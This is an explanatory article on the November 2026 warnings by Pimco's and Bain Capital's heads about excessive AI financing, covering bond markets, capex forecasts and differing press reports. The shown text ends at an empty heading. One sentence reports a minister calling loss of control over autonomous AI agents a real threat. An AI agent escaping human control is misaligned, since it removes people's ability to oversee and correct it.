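# The Pimco and Bain Capital warnings of an AI bubble at the Hong Kong investment summit, November 2026

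## What was the Hong Kong summit, and what was worrying investors in autumn 2026?

The Global Financial Leaders' Investment Summit is an annual meeting of the heads of large banks, investment funds and insurers. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), the city's de facto central bank, has organised it since 2022. The fifth summit ran from 2 to 4 November 2026. Two speakers at the main session on 3 November warned about the money going into artificial intelligence. Emmanuel Roman, chief executive of the bond manager Pimco, said that AI financing would at some point become too much and something would break. John Connaughton, chairman of the investment firm Bain Capital, said that some AI bubbles, meaning prices that plausible future earnings cannot justify, would eventually burst. A few hours earlier, the Nasdaq 100, an index of large American companies, mostly in technology, had closed about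 10% below its October high.

### The summit

The HKMA counted about 280 finance leaders at the 2026 summit, roughly 120 of them group chairs or chief executives, according to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong Summit Draws About 280 Finance Leaders Before Investor Forum* (2026). They came from banks, securities firms, insurers, hedge funds, private equity and venture capital, and from pension funds and other institutions whose money these firms manage. The year before, HKMA (2025) counted about 300 attendees, including over 100 chairs or chief executives. Counts for all three days are higher than those for the main session. 信報財經新聞's *投資峰會丨為期三天峰會吸引逾300位與會者* (2026), a Hong Kong newspaper report, gives more than 300 for 2026, and HKMA's *Global Financial Leaders' Investment Summit* records more than 350 for the three-day meeting of 2023.

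The programme opened on the Monday evening with a dinner at The Henderson, an office tower. A panel there, which included Yang Zhilin, founder of the Chinese AI developer Moonshot AI, discussed AI and robotics (信報財經新聞, *國際金融領袖投資峰會歡迎晚宴 科技為善專題對談*, 2026). The main session followed on Tuesday at the Four Seasons Hotel, where the heads of Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs held a discussion (예, *월가 수장들, 기업 실적·AI 수요에 기대..."아시아 투자 기회 주목*, 2026). On Wednesday the HKMA, the Hong Kong Academy of Finance and the city's securities regulator held an invitation-only closing forum for investors.

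The summit's English theme was "Rethinking the Playbook". Eddie Yue, the HKMA's chief executive, explained it in an opening speech, according to Now財經台's *【領袖峰會】余偉文：峰會讓各界深入思考如何應對未來風險* (2026). Yue said the financial system had held up well through changes in trade policy, more wars and fast-moving technology. He said that by rethinking their rules, the leaders present would have a better chance of avoiding damage next time, or at least of reducing it.

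The summit also serves to promote Hong Kong. Much of *综述：国际金融界人士认为香港作为国际金融中心持续闪耀* (刘 and 郑, 2026), a report for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, consists of bank chiefs praising the city as a gateway to mainland China. But the Hong Kong government's own account also included doubts about AI. *投資峰會匯聚國際金融領袖* (香港政府新聞網, 2026), published on the government's news page, reports a few points from the day that Financial Secretary Paul Chan highlighted for reporters. Chan said that guests liked AI's long-term potential but were also asking whether such huge spending would produce real returns. He added that the cost of capital had stayed fairly high, and that investors should look at how competitive a company is rather than count on cheap financing to support it.

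### Roman, Connaughton and their firms

Pimco (the Pacific Investment Management Company) is a Californian firm, owned by the German insurer Allianz, that invests about $2.3 trillion for pension funds, insurers and individual savers. It puts most of the money into bonds, so it is mainly a lender to governments and companies, including companies building for AI. Roman has run it since 2016.

Bain Capital is a private investment firm based in Boston. Partners from the consultancy Bain & Company founded it in 1984, but the two are separate businesses. Bain Capital has a lending arm, but it is best known for private equity, which means raising money from large investors, buying whole companies (usually with a good deal of borrowed money), and trying to sell them at a profit some years later. As an owner, a private equity firm worries mainly about having paid too much, while a bond manager worries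 mainly about not getting the money back. Roman talked about financing and Connaughton about bubbles, roughly as one would expect from their trades.

### How companies pay for AI

The spending in question is AI capex, or capital expenditure on data centres, chips, networking equipment and power. Most of it comes from the hyperscalers, the companies with the largest computing operations, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Oracle. On the day of the main session, AsiaOne's *Big-ticket tech deals need to keep pace with AI boom* (2026) put big technology companies' combined 2026 spending at more than $730 billion, up from an earlier figure of about $700 billion.

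In the first years of the boom, these companies could pay for most of this out of their own earnings from advertising, software and cloud computing. A company that builds a data centre with its own cash takes on no debt, so if the data centre disappoints, only the shareholders lose money. The usual way to check whether a company can still do this is its free cash flow, the cash left over after running costs and capex. In October 2026 the rating agency S&P forecast, as AsiaOne reported, that the six largest US hyperscalers (S&P adds SpaceX to the five above) would spend more than $7 trillion on data centres and other AI capex between 2025 and 2030. It expected their free cash flow to be negative until at least 2027. The forecast averages nearly $1.2 trillion a year, far enough above the 2026 figure to show that S&P expects spending to rise well beyond that year's level, even though the two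 figures may not cover quite the same companies.

A company with negative free cash flow must draw down its savings or raise money from outside, and by autumn 2026 companies were raising outside money in several ways. The simplest is the corporate bond, which a company sells to many investors at once on a public market. Alphabet was selling €6 billion in bonds on Monday 2 November, the evening of the summit dinner.

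Other loans are made outside the public market. In private credit, an investment fund lends directly to a borrower and usually keeps the loan. In project debt, the developer sets up a separate company to own a single data centre. That company borrows the cost of the building and repays the loan from the tenant's rent. If the rent stops, the lenders can take the building, but they usually have no claim on the rest of the tenant's business unless the tenant has given a guarantee. The sums had become very large. AsiaOne reported that, in the week before the summit, the investment firm Blackstone and three banks (Morgan Stanley, Citi and Bank of America) agreed to provide $63 billion for Broadcom chips and networking equipment that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, will use.

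The remaining way to raise money is to sell new shares. Jon Gray, Blackstone's president, told the summit that Meta, Google and Oracle were raising equity and that SpaceX and Anthropic were going public. EconoTimes reported that he was describing possible share sales by the first three, so his remarks suggest where funding was heading but don't establish that those sales had happened. Technology companies in the Asia-Pacific region raised $125.8 billion in outside funding in the first three quarters of 2026, about three and a half times the $36 billion raised a year earlier. Chipmakers and other AI-related companies accounted for most of the growth.

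### Bonds, shares and who loses first

A bond is a loan cut into pieces that investors can trade. If a company sells a ten-year bond for $1,000 and promises to pay $50 a year in interest and return the $1,000 at the end, a buyer who pays $1,000 earns 5% a year, which is the bond's yield. If interest rates then rise and similar companies have to offer 6% on new bonds, nobody will pay $1,000 for the old one, because it still pays only $50 a year. Its price has to drop to about $926 for a new buyer to earn 6% as well. So a bond's price falls when its yield rises, and the first owner has lost 7% on paper even though the company has not missed a payment.

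Part of the yield is what a government would pay to borrow for the same length of time. The rest is the credit spread, which compensates lenders for the risk that the company fails to repay. The spread widens when investors get nervous about a borrower or have more of its bonds than they want. The company's existing bonds then lose value, and it has to pay more interest on new ones.

Lenders and shareholders in the same company run quite different risks. Suppose a data-centre business is worth $100 million, with $60 million of debt and $40 million of shareholders' money. Ignoring interest, if its value rises to $150 million, the lenders still get $60 million, while the shareholders' stake grows from $40 million to $90 million. If the value falls to $70 million, the lenders can still be repaid in full, but the shareholders have lost three quarters of their stake. Lenders lose money only if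 the value falls below $60 million. At $40 million, the lenders lose a third of their money and the shareholders have nothing left.

Shareholders in an AI company therefore need the technology to earn a great deal, because investors have already priced in high earnings, while lenders need it to earn only enough to repay them on time. Timing matters because companies seldom repay a large bond out of cash. They usually refinance, taking on new debt at the current market rate to pay off the old. A company with sound prospects can still fail to repay its lenders if a debt falls due when nobody wants to lend.

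### The sell-off

Concern about AI had been growing for some weeks before the summit. On 7 October two business conferences met in Singapore, the Milken Institute Asia Summit and the Forbes Global CEO Conference, and Reuters' *Existential threats join bubble fears as AI mood sobers at Singapore forums* (2026) found investors and policymakers there more cautious than before. Earlier worries had centred on share prices. Now people also worried that the spending on AI might never pay off, and about dangers that don't appear in company accounts, such as AI-designed bioweapons. Vivian Balakrishnan, Singapore's foreign minister, called loss of control over autonomous AI agents "a real threat". AI companies had themselves added to these fears. In September the heads of the leading US laboratories had jointly called for slower development, and Anthropic planned to warn buyers of its shares that advanced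 AI could pose catastrophic risks to humanity.

Gil Luria, head of technology research at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, was less worried. He told the Canadian channel BNN Bloomberg that this was not a bubble, at least not yet, because the big technology companies were trading at low multiples of earnings by their own past standards.

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta then all signalled with their quarterly results that they would not slow their spending, and Meta's shares fell after it reported in October. A year or two earlier, investors would probably have welcomed this. Steve Sosnick, chief strategist at Interactive Brokers, said in MarketWatch's *Nasdaq-100 tumbles into its third correction this year as AI worries mount* (2026) that investors had long taken it for granted that "all money spent on artificial intelligence was well spent", and that people were now questioning assumptions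 of that kind.

Shares in chip makers, which sell the hyperscalers much of what they buy, fell the most. The Philadelphia Stock Exchange Semiconductor Index, the standard gauge of these shares, dropped 7.2% on Friday 30 October and another 3.4% on Monday 2 November, a combined fall of more than 10%, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in the economist Menzie Chinn's Econbrowser post *Nasdaq Correction* (2026). On the Friday, the index also closed below its 200-day average, a rough marker of the longer trend, for the first time since June 2025.

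The Nasdaq 100 fell 1.4% on the Monday, taking it into a correction, which is a fall of at least 10% from a recent high. Oil had become much cheaper that day on reports of progress towards peace talks with Iran. Cheaper oil normally helps technology shares, but they lost their early gains. A correction is much less severe than a crash, and this was the index's third of 2026. It had recovered from the first two. The S&P 500, which covers 500 large American companies across all industries, was only about 4% below its peak.

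That 4% made the market look somewhat healthier than it was. The S&P 500 gives the largest companies the most weight, so a few of them can hold the index up while many other stocks fall. On Tuesday in Hong Kong, after Monday's close in New York, Morgan Stanley's chief executive, Ted Pick, told the summit that most stocks in the major US indices were already down by nearly 10%.

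## What did Roman and Connaughton say, and how was it reported?

Roman gave his warning on the Tuesday morning, in a discussion with Jon Gray of Blackstone. He estimated that companies would raise about $10 trillion for AI over the next five years. The remark was first reported in a Chinese-language news flash at 10:10 Hong Kong time, and other outlets ran longer accounts later in the day. The reports differ on whether the $10 trillion was all debt, and in the Reuters version Roman sounds quite content with AI lending.

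### Roman's words

The closest thing to a record of his wording is *华尔街资管巨头：AI融资或走向过量 警惕转折下行* (2026), an article from the mainland Chinese financial news group Caixin. In English, part of the headline reads "AI financing may be heading for excess." The reporter, 王小青, filed from Hong Kong and took the article's photograph of Roman, and so was very probably in the room.

Caixin quoted two short statements by Roman in Chinese, and the reporter added the English in brackets after two of the phrases, "too much" and "going to break". In English, the passage means roughly that there is always a point at which it will be too much, and that at that point some things are going to break. Only the bracketed words are Roman's own English, and the rest has been translated into Chinese and back.

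Caixin's Chinese is a little milder than the English. Its verb for "going to break", 撑不住, is closer to "unable to hold up". Roman did not say when financing would become excessive or what would break. It could be a few overstretched developers, a private credit fund, or the whole market for new bonds, and these would be very different events.

Caixin paraphrased Roman as saying that AI financing was perhaps on its way to excess and that investors should watch for a downturn in the cycle. He did not say that financing was already excessive.

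Roman spoke alongside Gray, according to 钛媒体's *PIMCO首席执行官：与AI相关的融资规模未来五年可能增至约10万亿美元，达到过度水平* (2026), a news flash on the Chinese technology site TMTPost that cites an unnamed report. Gray's firm was one of the lenders in the Anthropic chip deal. AI financing was an expected subject that day because the HKMA's agenda listed AI infrastructure as a destination for investment and scheduled another discussion on how to finance AI, according to EconoTimes' *Blackstone's Jon Gray Expects AI Demand to Spur More Tech Fundraising* (2026).

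TMTPost also reported that Roman estimated AI companies would need about $2 trillion a year to pay for their capex, and that he compared this with a US bond market of about $12 trillion. The $12 trillion figure is far too small for the whole US bond market, since the federal government's debt alone is more than twice as large. Roman presumably meant corporate bonds, and either he or someone relaying his remarks left out the word "corporate".

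### The three triggers

Roman also named three events that, in Jin10's paraphrase, could set off a market adjustment: a further rise in US interest rates, an escalation of the war in the Middle East, and a financial crisis in the eurozone. Jin10, a Chinese market-news service, listed them in *华尔街巨头激辩AI泡沫，融资热潮暗藏多重风险！* (2026), which the financial site JRJ republished early on Tuesday afternoon. Roman called the pace of AI investment startling and said that some financing arrangements might be hard to sustain once the market turned down.

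This argument differs slightly from the one in Caixin. Caixin's quotation, read alone, suggests that the amount of financing was enough to break something. In Jin10's account, a shock from outside comes first, then the market falls, and only after that some of the arrangements fail. The two accounts are consistent if Roman meant that heavy financing makes the system fragile and that a shock exposes the weak points. That is the natural reading, but neither outlet reports him saying so.

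The evidence that Roman named these triggers is also weaker than the evidence that he said "too much". Jin10 put no speaker's words in quotation marks and named no reporter at the summit. It attributed some details about Pimco's trading to "people familiar with the matter", a stock phrase of international news agencies, so the article is probably a Chinese digest of an English-language report. Because Jin10 only paraphrased Roman, readers can't tell whether he offered the three events as a considered list or as a few quick examples when somebody asked what could go wrong.

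### Debt or financing?

The outlets also described the $10 trillion differently. 新浪财经 (2026), the finance arm of the Chinese portal Sina, called it demand for AI-related *debt* in its 10:10 flash. TMTPost, Jin10 and Caixin called it *financing* (融资), which can include money from selling shares.

| Hong Kong time, 3 November | Report | What the $10 trillion is | Roman's judgement, in translation unless quoted |
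|---|---|---|---|
| 10:10 | Sina | Demand for AI-related debt over five years | At some point the debt will become too large |
| 12:14 | TMTPost | AI-related financing, about $2 trillion a year | It will eventually become too large |
| 14:11 | Jin10 | AI financing, added up over five years | It will end up beyond what capital markets can reasonably bear |
| 14:37 | Caixin | New AI financing worldwide over five years | "Too much", and something is "going to break" |
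| 16:08 | AsiaOne, carrying Reuters | No figure | AI financing deals are attractive |

If Roman meant debt, he was predicting far more borrowing than if he meant all outside financing, which includes money raised by selling shares. For example, a company that pays for $100 billion of data centres by selling $40 billion of new shares and $60 billion of bonds has raised $100 billion of financing, but only $60 billion of it has to come from lenders such as Pimco. Even S&P's $7 trillion forecast for the hyperscalers includes what they pay for out of earnings.

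Both readings have some support. Roman runs a bond firm, and he compared the yearly $2 trillion with the bond market, which would be an odd comparison for share sales. Bond investors also often say "financing" when they mean borrowing. On the other hand, Sina's flash is only two sentences long and came out very quickly, and its writer may have changed "financing" to "debt". Sina made debt the subject of the sentence it quoted, while Caixin's version of what looks like the same sentence has no subject. Gray, who was sitting beside Roman, also spent part of that morning talking about companies raising equity.

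Roman most likely said "financing" and mainly meant borrowing, but this is a guess that only a recording or full transcript could confirm. Until one appears, it is safer to describe the figure as $10 trillion of AI financing, of which debt is a large but unknown share.

Sina and Caixin wrote that the total *will* reach $10 trillion, while TMTPost and Jin10 wrote that it *may*, so it is unclear whether Roman was giving a forecast or only describing a possibility. Jin10 also reported that Ted Pick of Morgan Stanley expected AI capex of $10 trillion to $15 trillion. This does not confirm Roman's figure, because Pick was talking about what companies will spend and Roman about what they will raise from outside.

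### Connaughton's words

Connaughton's remarks are much less well documented than Roman's. They come from two sentences in Jin10's article, both of which paraphrase him in Chinese. According to the first, he shares Roman's concern and thinks AI contains bubbles that may eventually burst. According to the second, he said some AI companies already have very high valuations and the real question is whether they can produce returns to match.

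The Chinese text includes "may" (可能), which makes the remark weaker than the short version, that some AI bubbles would eventually burst. Chinese nouns also don't usually mark the plural, so the sentence could equally mean that AI contains *a* bubble. That would be a claim about the whole industry, whereas "some bubbles" allows for many AI companies being sensibly priced. The second sentence favours the narrower reading, because Connaughton was talking about only some companies there. He asked whether these companies would earn enough but, in Jin10's account, did not answer the question.

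None of these reports attributes the word "bubble" to Roman. He talked about too much financing, which is a worry about whether borrowers can keep raising and repaying money, and they can run into trouble even when share prices are reasonable. Jin10's headline, which translates as "Wall Street giants in heated debate over AI bubble", applied the word to everyone in the article. Connaughton probably did use it, since 泡沫 is the ordinary Chinese word for a financial bubble and a translator would be unlikely to choose it for a remark that was only about high valuations. However, no report directly quotes him saying it.

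### Two pictures of Roman

Reuters focused on other speakers. Its first report that morning, *Blackstone president says more tech sector fundraising ahead* (2026), was about Gray's remarks on raising equity. A longer version that afternoon, which AsiaOne ran, included many more speakers and warned in its first sentence that the industry could face a correction. Roman appears only in the last line, which paraphrases him as saying that AI financing deals were attractive and that Pimco had more coming. The report left out the $10 trillion and the three triggers, and did not mention Connaughton or use the word "bubble".

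Roman would have seemed optimistic to someone who read only Reuters and worried to someone who read only Caixin. One of the outlets may have misheard him, but both reports could be accurate, because "attractive" describes the deals on offer in November 2026 and "too much" describes a total that builds up over five years.

A lender can easily find data-centre loans attractive and still expect some borrowers to have trouble refinancing. Suppose a loan pays 3 percentage points a year more than a government bond. The lender expects one such loan in 20 to fail each year, and to lose 40% of the money when it does. Expected losses are then 2 points a year (5% of 40%), so the lender still expects to earn 1 point more than on the government bond. The same lender may think that in three years so many borrowers will need money at once that some will fail to refinance. Heavy borrowing may even be partly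 why the deals are attractive, since companies competing for lenders' money have to offer wider credit spreads.

According to Jin10's unnamed sources, Pimco joined the AI lending boom, then sold some of its bonds in time, hedged against changes in interest rates and stayed out of some later deals. This makes it harder to know what Reuters meant by "more coming for the firm". It could mean that Pimco planned to do more AI deals, or only that borrowers were bringing it more to consider.

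Roman had made a similar argument before. After First Brands, an American car-parts supplier that had borrowed heavily to buy other companies, went bankrupt in September 2025, he called the case a warning for private credit, according to the trade publication Investment Officer. He argued that complicated loans with little disclosure can look stable while the economy grows and fail quickly when it slows. He also said of Pimco, "We would benefit from a recession." A lender with spare cash can buy bonds cheaply in a downturn, so Pimco could benefit from the trouble Roman forecasts.

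Later in November, Pimco published a view that was more consistent with his warning than with the Reuters line. It argued that the AI boom was leaving the US economy more exposed to shocks and market swings, which strengthened the case for owning US government bonds and other high-quality bonds (财联社's *Pimco称AI带来的颠覆性风险提升债券吸引力* (2026), a flash from the Chinese financial news agency Cailian Press). Most of those bonds do not fund data centres, although the strongest hyperscalers would also count as high-quality borrowers.

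### Cautious investors against cheerful banks

Caixin and Jin10 both reported that the summit had split over AI. Caixin wrote only that views diverged on whether AI capital spending would cause financial problems. Jin10 described a split by profession, with large asset managers worrying about excess and investment banks looking forward to the business, and it placed Roman and Connaughton with the asset managers.

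The speakers' views seem to have been less neatly divided than Jin10 reported. Jin10 grouped Gray with the bankers, although Blackstone manages other people's money, much as Pimco and Bain Capital do. It left out Daniel Pinto of JPMorgan, a banker who told the summit that he was bullish on AI but that there could be a correction. The Reuters line about attractive deals would also have blurred the division, because it put Roman partly on each side.

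In a video statement on the Hong Kong government's news page, 香港政府新聞網, Financial Secretary Paul Chan listed AI as one of three notable themes of the day, along with mainland China's financial policy and the rethinking of investment strategy. He did not name any speakers, and he moved directly from AI to what Hong Kong could do for technology companies, starting with raising money for them.

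## Is $10 trillion of AI financing in five years too much for the bond market?

Roman's estimate is $2 trillion a year, about 17% of the $12 trillion he compared it with. AI companies borrowed roughly a third of that $2 trillion in 2026, and lenders kept lending to them but were already asking for higher interest. Whether $2 trillion would be too much depends on how much of it is debt, how much cash the companies earn, and what share of their savings investors will put into one industry.

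### The $12 trillion market

Roman's $12 trillion almost exactly matches the total for US corporate bonds, which SIFMA, the trade association for American securities firms, put at $12.1 trillion in the middle of 2026 (*US Corporate Bonds Statistics*, 2026). The whole US bond market was $51.4 trillion, excluding bonds made from bundles of mortgages and other loans, according to SIFMA's *US Fixed Income Securities Statistics* (2026). Roman's $2 trillion is only about 4% of that larger total.

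The larger market matters if AI companies and governments compete for the same savings. On a Council on Foreign Relations podcast in August, *Could the AI Debt Problem Create the Next Financial Crisis?*, Sebastian Mallaby asked whether a few hundred billion dollars of AI debt could upset the almost $32 trillion market in US government bonds. His co-host, Rebecca Patterson, replied that the AI borrowing had arrived just as the government was running a deficit of nearly $2 trillion a year and inflation was above target. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was worried enough to suggest that AI companies sell fewer long-term bonds and more medium-term ones.

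Pimco's own research offered little support for Bessent's worry. Lotfi Karoui, a strategist at the firm, wrote in September that there was very little evidence of unexpectedly large AI bond sales pushing up government yields, TMTPost reported. The strain should therefore appear first in corporate bonds, so Roman was right to compare the financing with that market. But his comparison is uneven because the $10 trillion is a worldwide figure, according to Caixin, and the $12 trillion covers only the United States. Some of the money will come from outside the US market, as with Alphabet's euro bond sale during the summit.

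### Why 17% can mislead

The 17% compares money raised in one year with debt built up over many years. US companies issued $2.2 trillion of bonds in 2025, according to SIFMA's *Quarterly Report* (2026) on issuance. Yet the total outstanding rose by only about $395 billion, from $11.16 trillion to $11.55 trillion, according to SIFMA's *Quarterly Report* (2026) on outstanding debt. The two series don't cover exactly the same bonds, but roughly $1.8 trillion of the new bonds must have replaced ones that companies had paid off. Investors tend to lend repaid money again, so buying the new bonds didn't require $2.2 trillion of new savings.

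Roman's figure looks much bigger than 17% when compared with a year's issuance, because $2 trillion is about 90% of what US companies issued in 2025. But the market was growing quickly. Companies issued about $1.5 trillion in the first half of 2026 and another $650 billion in the third quarter (SIFMA's *Key Takeaways for 3Q26* (2026)), nearly matching the 2025 total in nine months. At that pace, $2 trillion would be about 70% of a year's issuance.

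Repayments also free up limited money for AI borrowers, because most companies that pay off a bond want to borrow the same amount again. Barnes (2026) reported in *Surging issuance reflects confidence overcoming uncertainty* that banks estimated more than $1 trillion of corporate debt would need refinancing in 2026. New data centres need additional lending, so the growth in outstanding bonds is the harder test for the market. If all of Roman's $2 trillion came as additional US corporate bonds, the market would have to grow about five times as fast as it did in 2025.

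Investors do have other money to draw on. Interest on $12 trillion of bonds at around 5% is about $600 billion a year, and pension funds and insurers also receive new contributions and premiums. Investors can also sell shares or government bonds to buy corporate bonds if the yields are high enough. Yields of about 5% were enough to attract buyers early in 2026, when first-quarter borrowing by the safer US companies rose 18% from a year earlier to a first-quarter record (MUFG's *Resilient USD Issuance Markets Post Record First Quarter* (2026)).

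### Subtracting the companies' own cash

S&P's $7 trillion forecast for the six largest hyperscalers covers six years, 2025 to 2030, rather than Roman's five. The forecast comes from an outlook dated 3 September, according to EconoTimes' *S&P Executive Says Hyperscalers May Carry More AI Debt Than Is Visible* (2026), although AsiaOne dated it to October. S&P also did not expect the companies' free cash flow to recover until 2029 (S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026)).

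Estimating borrowing from spending requires a guess at how much cash the companies will bring in. Saxena (2026) reported in *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026* that spending would take up almost all the cash from the companies' operations that year, while S&P expected spending to slightly exceed it. With 2026 capex at about $730 billion, $700 billion is a fair estimate of that cash. The table below shows two cases from 2027 onwards, one in which the cash grows by 15% a year and one in which it stays at $700 billion. Both assume that all of it goes into AI, with nothing left for dividends or share buybacks.

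The table leaves out $730 billion for 2026 and an assumed $400 billion for 2025 from S&P's forecast, since the companies have already spent most of that. It also includes a Goldman Sachs estimate of $7.6 trillion for the whole industry over five years, which investingLive (2026) reported in June, and Ted Pick's $10 trillion to $15 trillion, assuming he also meant five years. The last column uses a guess that companies raise a fifth of the outside money by selling shares.

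| Estimate | Spending | Outside money needed | Borrowing per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P: six hyperscalers, 2027–2030 | $5.9 trillion | $1.9–3.1 trillion | $380–620 billion |
| Goldman Sachs: whole industry, five years | $7.6 trillion | $2.2–4.1 trillion | $350–660 billion |
| Pick, low end | $10 trillion | $4.6–6.5 trillion | $730–1,040 billion |
| Pick, high end | $15 trillion | $9.6–11.5 trillion | $1,530–1,840 billion |
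| Roman | Not given | $10 trillion | $1,600 billion |

Roman's figure fits only with spending near the top of Pick's range. The industry would have to spend between $13.5 trillion and $15.4 trillion in five years to need $10 trillion from outside, around twice what Goldman expected it to spend. Roman may have foreseen spending on that scale, or he may have counted some of the companies' own cash as financing. In the second case, the companies would need to borrow much less than $2 trillion a year.

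Forecasts of this kind have been rising fast, so a figure that looks too high in November 2026 may soon seem reasonable. In January, Moody's expected at least $3 trillion to go into data centres over the following five years (Insurance Journal (2026)).

The table probably understates the need for borrowing. Most of the companies' cash has other claims on it, and developers with little cash also borrow to build data centres to rent to the hyperscalers. Borrowing in 2026 already matched or exceeded what the S&P and Goldman rows imply for later years, even though the hyperscalers were still covering nearly all their spending with cash from operations.

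Some investors thought this cash made the boom fairly safe. J.P. Morgan Asset Management noted that cash flow was paying for most of the AI build-out, unlike in earlier infrastructure booms. S&P Global agreed in *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) that the financing was not yet as fragile as in the late-1990s dot-com boom. It saw the main danger in the move from cash to debt before the returns arrive, and the 2026 borrowing figures show that this move was well under way.

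### How much AI companies borrowed in 2026

Companies around the world had issued $599 billion of AI-linked debt by late November 2026, compared with $226 billion in all of 2025, according to *全球AI相关债务发行今年迄今达5990亿美元 较2025年全年翻倍有余* (2026), a short report on the Chinese financial site 金融界. Most of it came from investment-grade borrowers, which rating agencies consider fairly unlikely to default. Riskier companies raised the rest through junk bonds, bank loans and private credit. Morgan Stanley had forecast in June that the year's total would pass $570 billion (Austin Globe's *Morgan Stanley sees AI debt issuance more than doubling*), and it had done so by late November.

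Other counts differ because "AI-linked" has no standard definition. EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) reported a Federal Reserve measure of more than $680 billion. The Fed's data exclude one common type of private placement, in which a company sells debt directly to a few investors, so the Fed probably reached the higher total by treating more companies as AI-related. Bloomberg counted only bonds from hyperscalers and data-centre developers, which totalled nearly $368 billion at the end of October, more than six times the figure for the same period of 2025 (华尔街见闻's *AI争夺资本！全球债券发售量已破历史记录* (2026), a Chinese digest of Bloomberg's report).

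At the pace of the $599 billion count, AI companies would borrow about $650 billion in 2026. Roman's total, less a fifth for share sales, leaves $8 trillion to borrow over the next five years. To raise that much, they would have to increase their borrowing by about 32% every year through 2031. Borrowing grew much faster than that in 2026, when it nearly tripled. But in 2031 alone, the companies would need about $2.6 trillion, more than US companies in all industries raised from bonds in 2025.

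None of these counts includes everything the hyperscalers may have to pay. Mark Habib, who oversees digital infrastructure at S&P Global Ratings, told a London roundtable in October that hyperscalers sometimes in effect guarantee data-centre projects or back smaller AI companies. EconoTimes reported that some of these promises may not appear in company accounts or in the deals S&P rates, and that Habib had no estimate of their size. The Bank of England put the hyperscalers' potential exposure at just over $4 trillion, counting debt and off-balance-sheet commitments.

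### What "too much" means to a lender

A bond market has no fixed capacity. Lenders can nearly always find money for a higher yield, but they have limits on how much they can lend to one borrower or industry, and a higher yield doesn't raise those limits.

A fund with $10 billion of bonds and a rule that no company may make up more than 2% of them can hold $200 million of Amazon's debt. After that, it has to refuse Amazon's next bond or sell some of the old ones, even if its manager thinks the new bond is a bargain. The dollar limit rises only as the fund grows. If the fund grows by 5% a year while Amazon's debt grows by 30%, Amazon will soon have to find other buyers. Funds that track a bond index buy more of a company's bonds as it borrows more, but they can't buy everything that other investors turn down.

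By late October, Amazon was the world's fourth-largest bond issuer of 2026, behind Germany, the European Union and Italy, according to 华尔街见闻. Five of the ten largest corporate issuers in the United States were technology companies. If AI companies sold $8 trillion of additional US corporate bonds over five years while other companies only refinanced existing debt, AI would account for about 40% of the market. A pension fund that buys corporate bonds to spread its risk across the economy would then have about two fifths of those bonds tied to a single technology.

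Credit ratings also limit borrowing, because many investors are allowed to hold only investment-grade bonds. 华尔街见闻's *标普罕见拉响AI基建信用警报* (2026) summarises S&P's calculations of how much debt each hyperscaler can carry before its rating is in danger. S&P measures debt against EBITDA, a company's yearly earnings before interest, tax and the falling value of its equipment. Microsoft can owe only about one year's EBITDA, including leases and similar commitments, without endangering its very high rating. Oracle can owe 4.5 times its EBITDA, but only because its rating is already at the lowest investment-grade level. A downgrade would turn about $117 billion of Oracle's dollar bonds into junk, and some of their owners would have to sell them.

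S&P also noted that none of the six companies had published figures for the return on their AI investment, so its analysts had to assume that the spending would eventually pay off. Lenders don't have those figures either, but they can protect themselves by asking for a wider credit spread. If too few investors will buy the bonds at a price the borrower accepts, the company has to shrink the sale, postpone it or borrow somewhere else.

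### Signs of strain

Lenders had begun to charge AI companies more by October. 정 (2026) reported in *AI 투자에 美 회사채 발행 역대 최대...올해 1.76조 달러* that the average spread on AI-linked bonds was about 1.15 percentage points, compared with 0.78 for US investment-grade companies as a whole. The difference adds $37 million a year to the interest on a $10 billion bond, which is little for a company with Alphabet's earnings. The gap may also partly reflect the mix of companies in each group rather than a charge for AI itself.

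Weaker borrowers had a much harder time. 华尔街见闻 reported yields as high as 7.2% on bonds for individual US data-centre projects, even though they were rated investment grade. Investors sold the bonds of CoreWeave, a junk-rated company that rents computing power to Meta and others, because they were uneasy about its growing debt. The cost of insuring against default also rose sharply for Meta and Oracle. Some investors had stopped buying while they waited to see what happened.

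AI borrowing was one cause among several. Oil was expensive, investors were selling French government bonds, and some US government yields had reached their highest level since 2002. The effect of the amount of AI debt is easier to see in how a company's existing bonds react when it announces a new sale. Pimco found six deals in the previous year that were larger than investors expected, and each time the company's older bonds fell abnormally around the announcement (TMTPost). This suggests that the extra supply itself pushed prices down, but six deals chosen because they were surprises can't show how the market would handle a large increase that everyone expected.

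Borrowing continued despite these price rises. Companies issued $80 billion of AI-linked debt in November before the month was over, more than in any other month of the year except June, which had $115 billion (金融界). Investors had therefore come back within weeks of the October sell-off, and the hyperscalers, at least, had not reached Roman's breaking point. Neil Sun, a portfolio manager at RBC Global Asset Management, had described the trouble in October as short-term difficulty in digesting supply, and the November figure fits that description well. Habib said S&P saw no major mismatch between its ratings and the market that would call for a change.

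### Can strict lenders prevent the excess?

The wider spreads could be good news. Tighter AI financing in the bond market helps reduce the risk of a bubble, according to a Wall Street strategist cited in a Caixin headline on 20 October. The reasoning is that when money is cheap, developers can borrow for nearly any data centre, including ones that will struggle to find tenants. When lenders ask for 7% instead of 5%, the worst projects are no longer worth building. Total debt then grows more slowly and may never reach Roman's $10 trillion. Jon Gray likewise told the summit that the rising cost of capital and investors' scepticism would slow AI investment but not change its direction (AsiaOne).

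The companies spending the most are the least sensitive to interest rates. AllianceBernstein's head of investment-grade credit said in October that higher borrowing costs were not holding back funding, because much of it came from technology companies that pay little attention to rates (정). Higher yields mostly stop the smaller developers. Some of these can then ask a hyperscaler for a guarantee and borrow on the strength of its credit. The data centre still gets built, and the guarantee adds to the hidden commitments that worried Habib.

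Lenders who tighten their terms gradually give developers time to cancel plans before spending much. If lenders all tighten sharply in the same month, they also cut off half-finished data centres and sound companies that need to refinance. Lenders stopped well short of that in October, but AI companies were then borrowing at only about a third of the yearly rate Roman expected.

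## How could higher rates, war or a eurozone crisis break AI financing?

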